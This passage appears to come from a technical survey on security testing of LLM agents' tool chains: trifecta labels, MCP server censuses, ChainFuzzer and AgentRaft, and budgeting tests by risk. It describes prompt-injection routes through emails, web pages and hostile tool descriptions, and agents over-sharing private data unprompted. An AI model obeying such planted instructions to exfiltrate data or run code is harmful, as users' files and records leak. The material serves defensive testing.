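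Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the pattern into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can "change state or communicate externally". An agent that needs all three should run only with supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta concedes that a user may approve a warning without reading it. Zhao and colleagues also cite usage statistics in which about 20% of new users, and over 40% of experienced ones, turn on full automatic approval, so they don't see a warning at all.

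In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the words "change state" because his own pattern covers only data theft. Meta's diagram had marked untrusted input combined with state changes as "safe" if the agent had no private data. Willison objected that this pair can still cause harm, and he reported that Meta then changed the wording to "lower risk".

### Labelling the office assistant's tools

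In this table, "yes" marks what a tool is for, and "possible" marks something else it can do.

| Tool | Untrusted input | Private data | Outbound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| web_search | yes | | possible |
| fetch_page | yes | | possible |
| read_email | yes | yes | |
| search_files | | yes | |
| read_file | | yes | |
| query_database | | yes | |
| write_file | | | |
| delete_file | | | |
| send_email | | | yes |
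| post_message | | | yes |
| http_request | possible | | yes |
| run_code | possible | possible | possible |

Counting only the "yes" labels, the assistant has three input tools, four private-data tools and three outbound tools. These form 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 triples with an input tool first, a private-data tool second and an outbound tool third, about 2% of all 1,728 triples. Three of the 36 use read_email for both input and private data. A single call to read_email can return both the attacker's message and the user's own mail, so these three can be shortened to two-tool chains, such as read_email followed by send_email.

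The "possible" labels matter because an attacker can use a tool for something its developer never intended. An attacker might plant instructions for the assistant to fetch a page from the attacker's server, with a client's phone number at the end of the address. The server receives the number even if no such page exists. Willison therefore counts any tool that can make an HTTP request as a possible way to send data out. A search query can carry data too, although it goes to the search company, so the attacker would need some way to see it. Counting both web_search and fetch_page as outbound gives 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 triples.

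http_request returns a reply written by the other server, so it is also an input tool. Depending on its restrictions, run_code can download a page, read a file or send data out, so it fits every role. These labels give 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 triples. One of them is run_code three times in a row, which a single call could replace.

| Labels used | Matching triples | Share of six-call chains that contain the pattern |
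| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose only | 36 | 21% |
| web_search and fetch_page also outbound | 60 | 30% |
| http_request also input, run_code in every role | 150 | 54% |

The last column counts every six-call chain in which separate calls fill the three roles in order, with any other calls before, between or after them. Longer chains are more likely to contain this pattern, so the pattern quickly stops being useful for choosing which ones to test. A tester can instead start with the matching triples and add other calls only when there is a reason, such as a carrier that needs an extra step.

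These counts also assume that the attacker's text arrives before the agent reads the private data. But if the assistant has already read a contract when it opens a malicious page, the contract is still in its history and the next call can send it out. Allowing the first two roles in either order raises the number of triples from 36 to 69, rather than 72, because the three triples with two calls to read_email fit both orders and are counted only once. With the widest labels, the number rises from 150 to 276.

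The choice of labels can therefore change the number of triples severalfold, and labels based on a tool's intended purpose miss most of the triples that an attacker could use. Labels should record what a tool can do in its actual setup. If run_code works in a sandbox with no network connection and no access to the user's files, it loses all three labels, and the number of triples falls from 150 to 80.

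General-purpose tools weaken the method because they match every pattern. If all twelve tools could do everything that run_code can, all 1,728 triples would match and the labels would not rule any out. In a post on tool labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) similarly writes that one injected instruction is enough to make an agent leak data if it can run any shell command. The commands such an agent runs matter more than which tools it calls.

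### The labels that MCP provides

MCP already has four optional labels for a tool's behaviour. They record whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with an "open world" of outside parties. If a server leaves them out, applications should assume that the tool can make destructive changes and that it reaches the outside world.

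A tester can't identify the trifecta from these labels alone, because none of them marks private data, and the open-world label covers both fetch_page and send_email, so it doesn't separate reading a stranger's text from sending something out. A server can also give its tools false labels, so the specification requires applications to treat labels from untrusted servers as untrusted. As of March 2026, developers had made five proposals for new labels or closely related features. GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote one of them, a draft on trust and sensitivity, after running into gaps in their own use of MCP.

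### A census of public servers

Zhao and colleagues surveyed 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers, using three labels that closely match the trifecta. For each server, a language model read the descriptions and input schemas of all the tools, assigned labels and gave its reasons. Three people then reviewed each result and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage flagged 5,666 tools, or 46%, as potentially risky.

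The researchers then tried to use the flagged tools in Cursor, an AI code editor. An automated script entered a request that named each tool, and where possible the researchers planted fake secrets to show whether the tool read or sent them. A model examined the logs, and three people checked its conclusions. They confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the total, on 370 servers.

| Capability | Confirmed tools | Servers with such a tool |
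| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrusted input | 487 | 128 |
| Private data | 406 | 155 |
| Outbound | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

(The server counts are slightly inconsistent: the paper's breakdown by combination of capabilities adds up to 368 servers, not 370.)

The other 4,604 flagged tools could still be harmful. About 30% of the servers required accounts that the researchers had difficulty getting, some needed complicated supporting software, and several didn't run reliably. The survey also excluded servers that a user can't start with a single packaged command. The number of tools that can play a part in these attacks is therefore probably higher than 1,062.

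### Servers that become dangerous together

Nearly all of these servers had only one of the three capabilities: 121 had input tools, 149 had private-data tools and 89 had outbound tools. A reviewer who checked each server separately would find all three capabilities on only two of the 1,360. But combining one server from each of those three groups also brings all three capabilities together. There are about 1.6 million such combinations, although nobody will install most of them.

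Two servers can be enough to create a dangerous chain. Suppose one offers search_files and read_file, and the other offers web_search and fetch_page. Neither can leak the user's files alone, because the file server can't contact anyone and the web server can't read the files. Together they allow fetch_page → read_file → fetch_page, in which the first call brings in the attacker's instructions and the last sends the file's contents out in a web address. A tester who labels tools by their intended purpose would find no matching triples, because neither server has a tool meant for sending.

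This is why Meta's rule applies to a session. Model Context Protocol likewise describes risk as a property of the session, not of any single server. Users often create the combination without a security review. In *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025), a product manager connects an agent to email, customer support, two project trackers and a data warehouse for everyday work. A customer can then use a support ticket to direct the agent to the data warehouse, which the customer cannot reach directly.

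Zhao and colleagues tested whether such combinations work in practice. They built ten chains from popular tools, nine of which spanned different servers, and planted instructions in the content the first tool would read. With automatic approval turned on in Cursor, nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten attempts, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never leaked data combined a web scraper, a tool for reading work plans and a tool that creates folders in a music collection. The researchers suggest that models are harder to steer through unrelated tools, but ten chains are too few to establish this.

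The results also depended heavily on the model. In a separate test of one chain (fetch a page, read a file, send an email), GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the file in 53 of 75. These models are old now and, more importantly, the test used only three fixed prompts, while a real attacker can keep changing the wording. Willison describes a study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which adaptive attacks got past 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% for most. A few failed attacks are therefore weak grounds for dropping a chain from the test plan.

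### Patterns beyond data theft

Other harms require other labels, and often only two of them.

| Pattern | Possible harm | Example for the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| untrusted input, destructive change | lost or overwritten files | read_email, delete_file |
| untrusted input, code execution | a stranger's program runs | fetch_page, run_code |
| untrusted input, payment | an unwanted order | read_email, http_request |
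| untrusted input, permission change | an outsider gains access | read_email, run_code |
| private data, outbound | an accidental leak | query_database, http_request |

Invariant Labs' scanner has a separate warning for destructive flows, which the company says can cause permanent damage and have only two components. The assistant has few enough of these pairs to test them all. Its three input tools and two tools for changing files make six pairs. Under the wider labels, which include five input tools and add run_code to the destructive tools, there are 15.

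An agent can cause code to run even if it has no tool for running code. In one scenario Zhao and colleagues describe, a message in a shared chat channel contains an instruction for the agent to add a line to a startup file. Whenever the user opens a new terminal window, that line downloads and runs the attacker's script. The agent only reads a message and writes a file. The write_file tool therefore needs the code-execution label too if it can write to startup files, but probably not if it can write only to a documents folder.

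Payments are a risk whenever an agent can order or book something. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests that a person confirm every reservation and deposit. The office assistant has no payment tool, but it could use http_request to place an order through a shop's online interface if it had access to the company's account. An agent can also waste money by making calls in a loop, which *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) includes in its list of 38 threats to MCP systems.

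Permission changes can expose data that the agent never reads. Suppose an attacker uses a planted email to get the assistant to run a script that shares a company folder with an outside account. The attacker can later download the files, even though the assistant never opened or sent them. A tester who checked only outgoing messages for private data would miss this, so the test should also compare permissions before and after the run.

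An agent can leak data without an attacker, as when the assistant sent a customer's whole record to an address-checking service. Errico and colleagues describe a helpful agent as an "inadvertent adversary" when it discloses data during an ordinary task. The tester needs only the private-data and outbound labels to look for these leaks, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 pairs by purpose. These tests use an ordinary request instead of planted instructions.

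Tool labels don't capture some harms. Shen and colleagues include the case where an agent infers a private fact from several sources that are individually harmless. The tools in that chain might all lack a private-data label. Labels also don't capture the loss of the archived contract, because delete_file has the same labels whether it removes a spare copy or the last one.

### Mistaken labels and too many matches

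In the census, reviewers agreed with 85.5% of the labels the model assigned (its precision), and the model found 98% of the labels the reviewers considered correct (its recall).

Labeling errors compound when a pattern needs three labels. The model's precision was 86.5% for input, 85.4% for private data and 81.1% for outbound. If errors are independent, a triple that the model flags has all three labels right only about 60% of the time (0.865 × 0.854 × 0.811). The same calculation for recall suggests it would find about 95% of the triples that match. Without human review, it would produce many false alarms but miss few matching chains.

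The recall figure may be too high. The reviewers saw the model's summary, reasoning and proposed labels before deciding, so they may have missed some of the same capabilities the model missed. The paper's table of the servers with the most risky tools lists only private-data tools for Desktop Commander, although LayerX had used that server to run downloaded code. A program that can run code can often also fetch and send data. The later checks in Cursor couldn't correct such omissions because the researchers wrote requests only for the capabilities they had already assigned.

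A missing label is usually worse than an unnecessary one, because it removes every chain that depends on it from testing, while an unnecessary label adds some tests that find nothing. Testers therefore have reason to label generously, though the number of matching chains grows quickly. For example, files and database records can contain text from outsiders, such as a downloaded report or a comment from a web form. If the tester also counts search_files, read_file and query_database as input tools, the number of matching triples rises from 150 to 240.

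Many matching chains also do ordinary work. If Dana emails to ask for the budget figures, the assistant calls read_email, read_file and send_email, which together complete the trifecta. A tester can run the chain twice, once with Dana's real request and once with a stranger's email asking for the same file, and check that only Dana receives the figures.

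## How can dangerous chains be found from the tools' code and descriptions?

Capability labels show that fetch_page and run_code make a dangerous pair, but not whether fetch_page's output can reach run_code. A tester can often find this out from the tools' code and descriptions by doing a *backward search*. The search starts at a sink and finds the tools that could supply its input, then the tools that could supply theirs, and so on back to a web page, an email or the user's request.

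### Searching backward from a sink

ChainFuzzer, a system built by Wu and colleagues, finds dangerous chains in five steps. Suppose a user asks the office assistant to find and apply a fix for a broken export script, and the assistant runs web_search, fetch_page, write_file and run_code.

To find the sinks, ChainFuzzer first searches each tool's source code for Python functions in its catalogue, which covers functions that run commands or code, contact other servers, fill in templates or query databases. It then traces each function's arguments backward to see whether they depend on the tool's inputs. For example, run_code counts as a sink tool if it reads the script at the path it receives and passes the text to Python's exec function. A backup tool that always runs the same command doesn't count, because the agent's inputs can't change it. The assistant's fetch_page and http_request tools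 would probably count too, since the agent chooses the address they contact.

The second step links each sink tool to the tools that could come before it, either directly (an output field matches an input) or indirectly (through a carrier). The search builds the example chain from its end:

| Link | Kind | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| write_file → run_code | indirect | run_code can run a file that write_file saved |
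| fetch_page → write_file | direct | write_file can save the text of the page |
| web_search → fetch_page | direct | each search result includes an address, which fetch_page needs |

Such rules can link far too many tools. Eight of the assistant's twelve tools return content, while the other four only confirm that they did something. All twelve accept some kind of text, so a rule that treated all text as interchangeable would allow 8 × 12 = 96 of the 144 transitions.

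In the third step, a language model therefore judges whether an agent would plausibly run each chain for a realistic task, and ChainFuzzer discards the implausible ones. The example chain should pass, since people look for fixes online and apply them. The filter may also discard chains that make sense only to an attacker.

The fourth step is to write a request that makes the agent run the chain. The first version spells out the steps: "Search the web for a fix for the export error, open the best result, save the script and run it." Suppose the assistant skips write_file and passes the code straight to run_code, which accepts code as well as a path. A language model compares the trace with the intended chain, identifies the cause of the difference, and changes only the part of the request that failed. The new version might say "save the script as fix.py, then run the saved file". Other common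 causes are a file that doesn't exist yet, an argument in the wrong format, and an agent that stops to ask for permission. ChainFuzzer repeats this until the agent has run the whole chain five times in a row, or until the budget runs out. (A later section discusses what five successes prove.)

In the last step, ChainFuzzer confirms the effect. It places test content where an attacker could, either in the user's request or in outside material such as the web page, and an oracle checks what happens at the sink. In the example, the page could contain a script that writes a harmless marker word to a log file. If the word appears in the log, the assistant has run untrusted code from the page. The model may refuse to handle content that looks malicious, which can hide a flaw that remains in the tools.

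### From 998 tools to 365 flaws

Wu and colleagues ran ChainFuzzer on 20 popular open-source agent applications.

| | Total | Average per application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | 998 | 49.9 |
| Sink tools | 199 | 10 |
| Candidate chains | 2,388 | 119 |
| Chains with a request that worked five times in a row | 2,213 | 111 |
| Confirmed flaws | 365 | 18 |
| Confirmed flaws that need several tools | 302 | 15 |

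Nineteen of the 20 applications had at least one confirmed flaw. The average of 119 candidates is less than a thousandth of the 125,000 three-call sequences possible with 50 tools. The actual reduction is larger because many candidates are longer than three calls.

To check the candidates, the researchers took ten chains from each application and looked in the code for evidence of every link. They found it for 714 of 740 links (96.49%), and every link was correct in 183 of the 200 chains (91.50%). A correct link means that data can pass from one tool to the next, which doesn't by itself make the chain dangerous.

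Rewriting the requests raised the share of attempts in which agents ran the intended chain from 27.05% to 95.45%. Without rewriting, ChainFuzzer confirmed only 96 flaws. But the rewritten requests still specify which steps the agent should take, so the 95.45% doesn't measure how often an ordinary request would lead to the same chain.

Without the search for chains, ChainFuzzer found 63 flaws, the same as the number of single-tool flaws in the full run. A system that never links tools can only find flaws that need one tool, so testing each tool separately would have missed 83% of the confirmed flaws.

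### Leaks and wrong emails

ChainFuzzer's search depends on its catalogue of sinks, which covers code, commands, templates, database queries and network requests. If the assistant sends an email to the wrong person or deletes the wrong file, ChainFuzzer reports nothing. It would also miss a customer's record leaked through http_request, because its oracle for network requests checks whether the agent contacted an internal address that outsiders shouldn't be able to reach, and a leak goes to an external address.

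A different choice of sinks can fill part of this gap. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of its six authors with ChainFuzzer, uses a similar search to find agents that send more data than the user wanted. Lin, Wu and colleagues marked by hand which tools return a user's information and which send data to other people, so send_email is a sink. To link tools, AgentRaft compares the types of their inputs and outputs, and a language model then reads the descriptions to judge whether each connection makes sense. This works without the tools' internal code, but it needs their output types, which MCP lets developers leave out.

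In one of their examples, the user asks an agent to email an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The agent reads the whole transaction record and also sends the credit card number and its security code. Lin and colleagues define over-exposed data as

(data sent − (data the user asked to send + data the receiving tool needs)) ∩ data the first tool returned

Here the minus sign removes items from a set, the plus sign joins two sets, and ∩ keeps only the items in both. In the earlier address check example, the phone number and the notes on the unpaid bill remain. A program can record what an agent sent, but deciding what a tool needed takes judgment, so three language models vote on it.

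The researchers built four agents, found 608 chains that lead from private data to an outside party, and ran each chain with about five different requests. They found over-exposure in 347 of the chains (57%) and in 38% of the individual requests. The agents used real tool functions, but the personal data was made up and the requests deliberately asked for only part of a record, so the 57% isn't an estimate of how often agents leak data in everyday use.

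### Links that the search doesn't find

As with labels, a missing link does more harm than a wrong one. Wu and colleagues measured only how many links were wrong. They give no recall figure, so nobody knows how many dangerous chains ChainFuzzer missed in the 20 applications, in addition to the 365 confirmed flaws.

Lin and colleagues measured AgentRaft's recall for links. It found 301 of 321 real links, or 93.77%, and added 11 wrong ones. Most of the missed links involved unusual data formats or dependencies that the descriptions didn't mention. A search finds a chain only if it finds every link. If misses are independent, a recall of 93.77% per link means finding about 82% of three-link chains and 77% of four-link chains.

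(The 321 links join 107 tools, an average of three next tools for each. This happens to match the earlier assumption that three tools make sense after any given call, although it counts only steps that pass data and comes from just four agents.)

The paper's coverage figure of almost 99% is less useful because it mainly shows how quickly AgentRaft finds the chains it is able to find. The figure refers to one of the four agents, where AgentRaft found 93 of 94 leaking chains within 150 requests. AgentRaft's full run on that agent also found exactly 94, and the paper describes no independent search for others.

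Another way to look for misses is to read the code of agents that a search did not flag. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,399 Python projects built on five agent frameworks. Its program uses the source code to trace how the developer connected prompts, agents, tools and memory, and reports cases where text from a prompt can reach the arguments of a sensitive tool. It flagged 238 projects, or 4.4%. The most common risk was a tool that sends data out, which appeared in 129 of them.

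Two of the researchers then inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine missed risks. The causes included tools that the program attaches only while it runs and commands hidden inside a developer's own functions. The analysis could miss well over 9% of all real risks, because agents without a report may greatly outnumber those with one. The paper doesn't give the ratio, but 73 of 100 sampled reports were correct, so if there were ten agents without a report for every report, the analysis would find 73 real risks for every 90 it missed, a recall of about 45%.

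### When data reaches a sink harmlessly

The other 27 sampled reports in that study were false alarms. In 25 of them, the data path was real but ended at something less serious than the program reported. Thirteen of these paths ended at code that only read files, seven at database queries that changed nothing, and five at restricted tools such as calculators.

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) illustrates the problem with three tools that contain the same function for running commands. The first passes the agent's input to the function. The second replaces the input with a fixed command. The third passes the input to the function only if the input is on a list of approved commands. A search for the function alone would report all three tools, although only the first lets the agent run arbitrary commands.

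Cui analysed 67 agent projects and found 23,866 places where the code does something potentially sensitive. For 41% of them, the analysis found evidence that an agent's input or other outside data could influence the operation. It found a possible safeguard for 13%. The preprint also examines 22 cases in which someone reproduced the behaviour. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting disclosure, and safeguards protected the other 20. These 22 came from a separate pilot set, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the 23,866 is harmless. They show why a tester has to run a candidate chain before calling it a flaw.

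ChainFuzzer does run its candidates, but it checks some kinds of flaw more strictly than others. For code, templates and database queries, the test content has to produce a visible effect. For commands, which account for 121 of the 365 flaws, the test content only has to influence the input to the function that runs the command. Such influence is normal for tools built to run any command they receive, and whether it is a flaw in those tools depends on who supplied the command.

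For 225 of the 365 flaws, the test content came from the user. This is a serious problem if strangers can use an agent that runs on a company's server. It matters less for an assistant on an employee's own computer, because the employee could run the same commands without it. The other 140 flaws (38%) came through outside content such as web pages or files, and these are more relevant to the employee's assistant. Network requests were the only category in which more flaws came through outside content (53) than from users (44).

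### A hostile tool before or after a trusted one

*Les Dissonances*, a 2026 NDSS security conference paper by Li, Cui and colleagues, tests what happens when one of an agent's tools is malicious, unlike the tools discussed so far. Models choose tools largely by their descriptions, so an attacker can get a malicious tool called by describing it as a helper for a popular one. Suppose an attacker gives the office assistant a tool whose description says it checks email addresses before send_email uses them. If the model follows that description, the new tool can record the recipient's address and return a different one.

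The scanner Chord takes a real tool as its target and has a language model write two hostile tools, one meant to run just before the target and one just after. It gives an agent five tasks that need the target, starting from a clean state each time. If the agent calls a hostile tool in fewer than three of the five runs, Chord revises that tool and tries again. It then tests separately whether the tool can collect data from the task and whether it can corrupt the target's input or output. In one run, a hostile tool changed a request for Netflix's share price to a request for Nike's.

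The researchers collected 281 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular agent frameworks, and tested the 66 they could set up without a paid account or a complicated environment.

| Result | Hostile tool before the target | Hostile tool after the target | Either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent called it | 47 | 35 | 50 (76%) |
| It collected data | 45 | 31 | 48 (73%) |
| It corrupted data | 35 | 25 | 45 (68%) |

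A tool counted as affected if the attack succeeded in at least one of five runs. A hostile tool that works only 20% of the time would therefore count as affecting about two thirds of its targets (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%). But the median success rate among the 50 tools was 100% when the hostile tool came first. When it came second, the median was 60% for LangChain and 80% for LlamaIndex.

These tests used GPT-4o. When the researchers tried the LangChain attacks on two other models, the success rate for hostile tools that came first fell from 75% to 58% with GPT-OSS 120B and to 26% with Llama 4 Scout. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more vulnerable because they better understand how the hostile tool supposedly fits into the task. Three models, none of them recent, are too few to tell whether this is a trend. Four existing defences made little difference in a test on ten of the tools.

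The 76% therefore depends at least as much on how the model responds to a misleading description as on the tools' code, so it is not the share of tools with faulty code. The study gives testers a reason to check any new tool from an unknown developer directly before and directly after each existing tool. With the assistant's twelve tools, that means 24 pairs. Testers also have to repeat these checks, because a tool can load its description from a server that changes it later.

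### Choosing between the approaches

A tester who can't analyse a tool's code can still run the tool to see what data it passes on. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) puts marked values in files, settings and arguments, calls MCP tools one at a time, and checks whether any of the values appear in text the model would read. It successfully ran servers from 35 of 100 repositories. In a second round with more carefully chosen arguments, 33 of these ran again and 12 exposed a marked value.

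This identifies tools that could supply the first half of a leak. However, the check can miss data that a tool alters before passing it on, and many tools do little without an account or realistic files. The second round also skipped tools that seemed likely to change or delete something.

| Approach | What it needs | What it can find | What it can't see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | tools' source code and a running agent | chains that end in code, command, template, query or network flaws | wrong emails, deletions and leaks to outsiders |
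| Lin and colleagues | tools' input and output types, descriptions and a running agent | private data sent without need | links that the descriptions don't mention |
| Wang and colleagues | the agent's source code | sensitive tools that a prompt can influence | whether the agent would make the call |
| Cui | source code | paths from an input to a sensitive operation, and possible safeguards | whether a safeguard works |
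| Li and colleagues | a tool that runs and a test agent | exposure to a hostile tool | harm from combining honest tools |
| Tan and colleagues | an MCP server that runs | data that a tool shows to the model | what the agent does next |

None of these approaches is designed to detect the loss of the contract, because tracking data between tools doesn't show that no copy is left. Detecting that still requires testing the tools in different orders.

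A team can roughly estimate the recall of its backward search from its own logs. The tester finds calls whose arguments came from an earlier tool's result and counts how many of these links between tools the search also found. If the search missed 10 of 100, its recall for links that agents commonly use is about 90%. Rare links hardly appear in logs, so the tester can add a few tools with known dangerous links to a test copy of the agent and check whether the search finds those links.

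## How should a limited test budget be divided?

Suppose the office assistant's testers have a budget of 1,000 test runs. They can find common chains in the log and dangerous ones through the labels and the backward search, and a covering design would include all 144 transitions. Running all of these tests often enough would exceed the budget, so the testers need a way to compare a routine chain with a rare but harmful one.

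### A risk score

One way is to multiply three numbers:

risk = how often the chain runs × chance that it fails × harm from a failure

| Chain | Runs per 1,000 sessions | Chance of failure | Harm | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| query_database, post_message | 200 | 0.5% | 1 | 1 |
| read_email, query_database, http_request | 0.1 | 5% | 1,000 | 5 |

A wrong figure in the team chat that somebody corrects the same day might count as one unit of harm, and a leaked customer record might count as 1,000. The score is the expected harm per 1,000 sessions. By this measure the second chain matters more, although it runs only once in 10,000 sessions.

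Software testers have long used similar scores. *Recent Results on Classifying Risk-Based Testing Approaches* (2018) defines risk as R = P × I, where P is the likelihood that a component contains a fault and I is the impact. A third factor, frequency, comes from usage-based testing. Elyasaf and colleagues combine all three factors and sum the results over every class of tests to get the system's expected loss.

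Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, gives an example of why frequency matters. Users spend 90% of their operations on A and 10% on B. Each has 10 faults, and the team can fix one fault per hour for 10 hours. Spending five hours on each leaves 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 faults, weighted by use. Spending nine hours on A and one on B leaves 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 weighted faults.

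However, dividing effort in proportion to use isn't the best choice even in this example, because spending all ten hours on A would leave only 0.1 × 10 = 1. If a fault in B did 20 times as much harm, the team should spend all ten hours on B instead. The team should spend each hour where it removes the most risk.

### Where the score misleads

The rare chain's frequency of 0.1 applies to ordinary use. If an attacker emails every employee a message that triggers the chain, it might run in 10 of every 1,000 sessions, and its score would rise from 5 to 500.

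Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that attackers can also respond to the defender's ranking. If they avoid the attacks ranked most likely, the ranking makes itself wrong. If they choose whichever attack the defender ranks most likely to succeed, even a random ranking would prove correct.

Secrecy doesn't fully solve this, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the two attacks or to 200,000 for both.

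| What the attacker knows | Expected lives saved by defending only B | Expected lives saved by defending both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the two percentages | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 540,000 | 576,000 |

In the first case, the attacker always chooses B. In the second, the attacker switches to A whenever B would fail, so protecting both is better, even though the defender's estimates are the same in both cases. Cox (2008) warned in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that such formulas can misdirect spending on protection. For chains that an attacker can trigger, testers can leave out frequency, rank the chains by harm and ease of attack, and spread tests over several routes.

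The chance of failure is also a guess until testing begins. If the rare chain failed 0.5% of the time instead of 5%, its score would be 0.5, below the ordinary chain's.

*Risk Based Testing and Metrics* (Amland, 1999) describes how a team made such guesses for a banking system with about 300 online transactions and 300 batch programs. For the batch programs, managers, designers and programmers met and rated each function from 1 to 3 on four indicators of likely failure: new or changed functionality, poor design, size and complexity. They calculated a weighted average for each function and divided it by the highest average. The worst function therefore always had a "probability" of 1, so the team could use the results to rank functions but not to estimate how often they would fail.

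The same team rated the cost of a fault from 1 to 3 and averaged the cost to the bank and the cost to the software vendor. If the harm in the rare chain were rated 3 instead of 1,000, the chain's score would fall from 5 to 0.015, far below the ordinary chain's. An average can also leave out someone the fault harms, such as the customer whose record leaks. DevelopSense's *Test Design With Risk In Mind* (2007) recommends describing each risk as a victim, a problem, a vulnerability and a threat, which at least makes testers consider who would be harmed. *Recent Results on Classifying Risk-Based Testing Approaches* recommends keeping probability and impact separate when setting risk levels, so that a severe but unlikely harm stays visible.

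### Separate quotas

Testers can reduce their dependence on the score by dividing the budget first and ranking chains only within each part. The 1,000 runs might go as follows:

| Quota | Tests | Runs of each | Total runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common chains | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Dangerous chains | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Pair coverage | 29 | 5 | 145 |
| Random chains | 31 | 5 | 155 |

These proportions are a matter of judgement. The advantage of splitting the budget is that a bad estimate of harm can change which dangerous chains get tested, but it can't reduce the number of runs for common chains.

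The first two quotas also serve different purposes. Pizza and Strigini distinguish "operational" testing, which chooses tests by their probability in real use, from "debug" testing, which looks for likely failures. Only tests that match real use can estimate how often users will see failures. If 10% of the assistant's dangerous tests fail, users won't necessarily see failures in 10% of sessions.

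Pair coverage guarantees a minimum level of testing for everything else. Amland's team also tested all functions to a minimum level, and gave extra tests to the customer's 20 most critical transactions and to any transaction with more than ten faults. The project took fewer hours than the team had estimated for a traditional approach, but that comparison doesn't show whether it found as many faults. Williams would exempt an operation from the minimum only if it is both very rare and non-critical.

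Fault detection also depends on whether the tests cover adjacent events or events that may have others in between. Elyasaf and colleagues planted faults in a messaging program and built suites of ten tests each. One fault appeared when two particular events were adjacent. Suites built to cover adjacent events caught it 71% of the time, compared with 20% for suites built to cover pairs in any order, adjacent or not, and 22% for random suites. But for a real fault in Moodle, an online learning platform, suites built to cover three events in any order had a 99% detection rate, compared with 51% for suites built to cover adjacent events. The 29 tests in the table cover adjacent calls. Adding two tests of twelve calls, one that runs through the whole list of tools and one that reverses it, would cover both orders of any two different tools, mostly with other calls in between.

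The random quota is meant to catch wrong assumptions. DevelopSense notes that risk-based testing targets anticipated problems, but testers sometimes find problems nobody anticipated. Random chains are probably most useful when drawn from the set that earlier filters discarded as senseless or harmless. If 5% of those chains are dangerous, a random sample of 31 has an 80% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95³¹). If only 1% are, the chance is 27%.

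### Choosing the next test by what it adds

Within a quota, testers can choose tests greedily. They first give each transition a weight based on its risk, then repeatedly pick the test that adds the most total weight from transitions that no chosen test covers yet.

Suppose the weights are 8 for write_file → run_code, 5 for search_files → read_file, 4 each for read_file → send_email and fetch_page → write_file, 3 for read_email → read_file, and 2 for read_file → write_file.

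| Candidate test | Value at first | After choosing D | After choosing D and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: search_files, read_file, send_email | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| B: read_email, read_file, send_email | 7 | 7 | chosen |
| C: fetch_page, write_file, run_code | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| D: search_files, read_file, write_file, run_code | 15 | chosen | chosen |

The method chooses D, then B, then C, which add 15, 7 and 4. Test A would then add nothing, because D and B already contain both its transitions. Each transition counts only once, so choosing other tests can lower a test's value but never raise it. Each chosen test therefore adds no more than the one before it.

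The greedy choice isn't always the best, but there is a limit to how much it can lose. Suppose the best possible set of k tests covers a total weight W. At every step, the tests in that set could together close the gap between W and what the greedy method has covered so far. At least one of them would close 1/k of the gap, and the greedy method picks something at least as good. After k steps the remaining gap is at most

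(1 − 1/k)ᵏ × W

which is always below 37% of W. The greedy method therefore covers at least 63% of what the best k tests would.

*SeqTG* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly additional tests stop covering many new pairs of settings. On 100 randomly generated configurations, two widely used greedy tools used about 40% of their tests to cover the last 10% of the pairs. The paper's own system uses a greedy tool for the easy pairs and slower, exact optimisation for the rest. The 40% figure may differ for sequences of calls, but a team that can't run enough tests for full coverage might need far fewer if it stops at 90%, as long as the uncovered pairs have low weights.

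Weighting transitions can, however, undervalue a dangerous chain. In the table, the value of C, which runs a stranger's script, drops from 12 to 4 because D also contains write_file → run_code. But D writes text from the user's own file, so it doesn't test the danger in C. The testers should therefore give the whole chain its own weight or make it compulsory. SeqTG supports compulsory combinations of settings and packs compatible ones into the same test before it covers the remaining pairs.

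Coverage is only a proxy for finding faults. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test suites for eight open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a suite covers predicts how well it detects faults. These projects were configurable software, so the same may not hold for agents.

### Moving tests to where failures appear

Once results come in, the testers can replace their guesses. Elyasaf and colleagues keep two counts for each class of tests, one for passes and one for failures. Both counts start at 1, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at first. The estimated failure rate is then

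(failures + 1) / (runs + 2)

(The paper calls the count of passes α in one section and uses α for failures in another.)

Multiplying this estimate by frequency and harm gives an updated risk score. The last chain in this table uses list_events from the calendar server, which the testers haven't tried yet.

| Chain | Runs | Failures | Estimated failure rate | Uses per 1,000 sessions | Harm | Risk |
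| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fetch_page, write_file, run_code | 10 | 2 | 25% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 25 |
| read_email, query_database, http_request | 20 | 0 | 4.5% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 4.5 |
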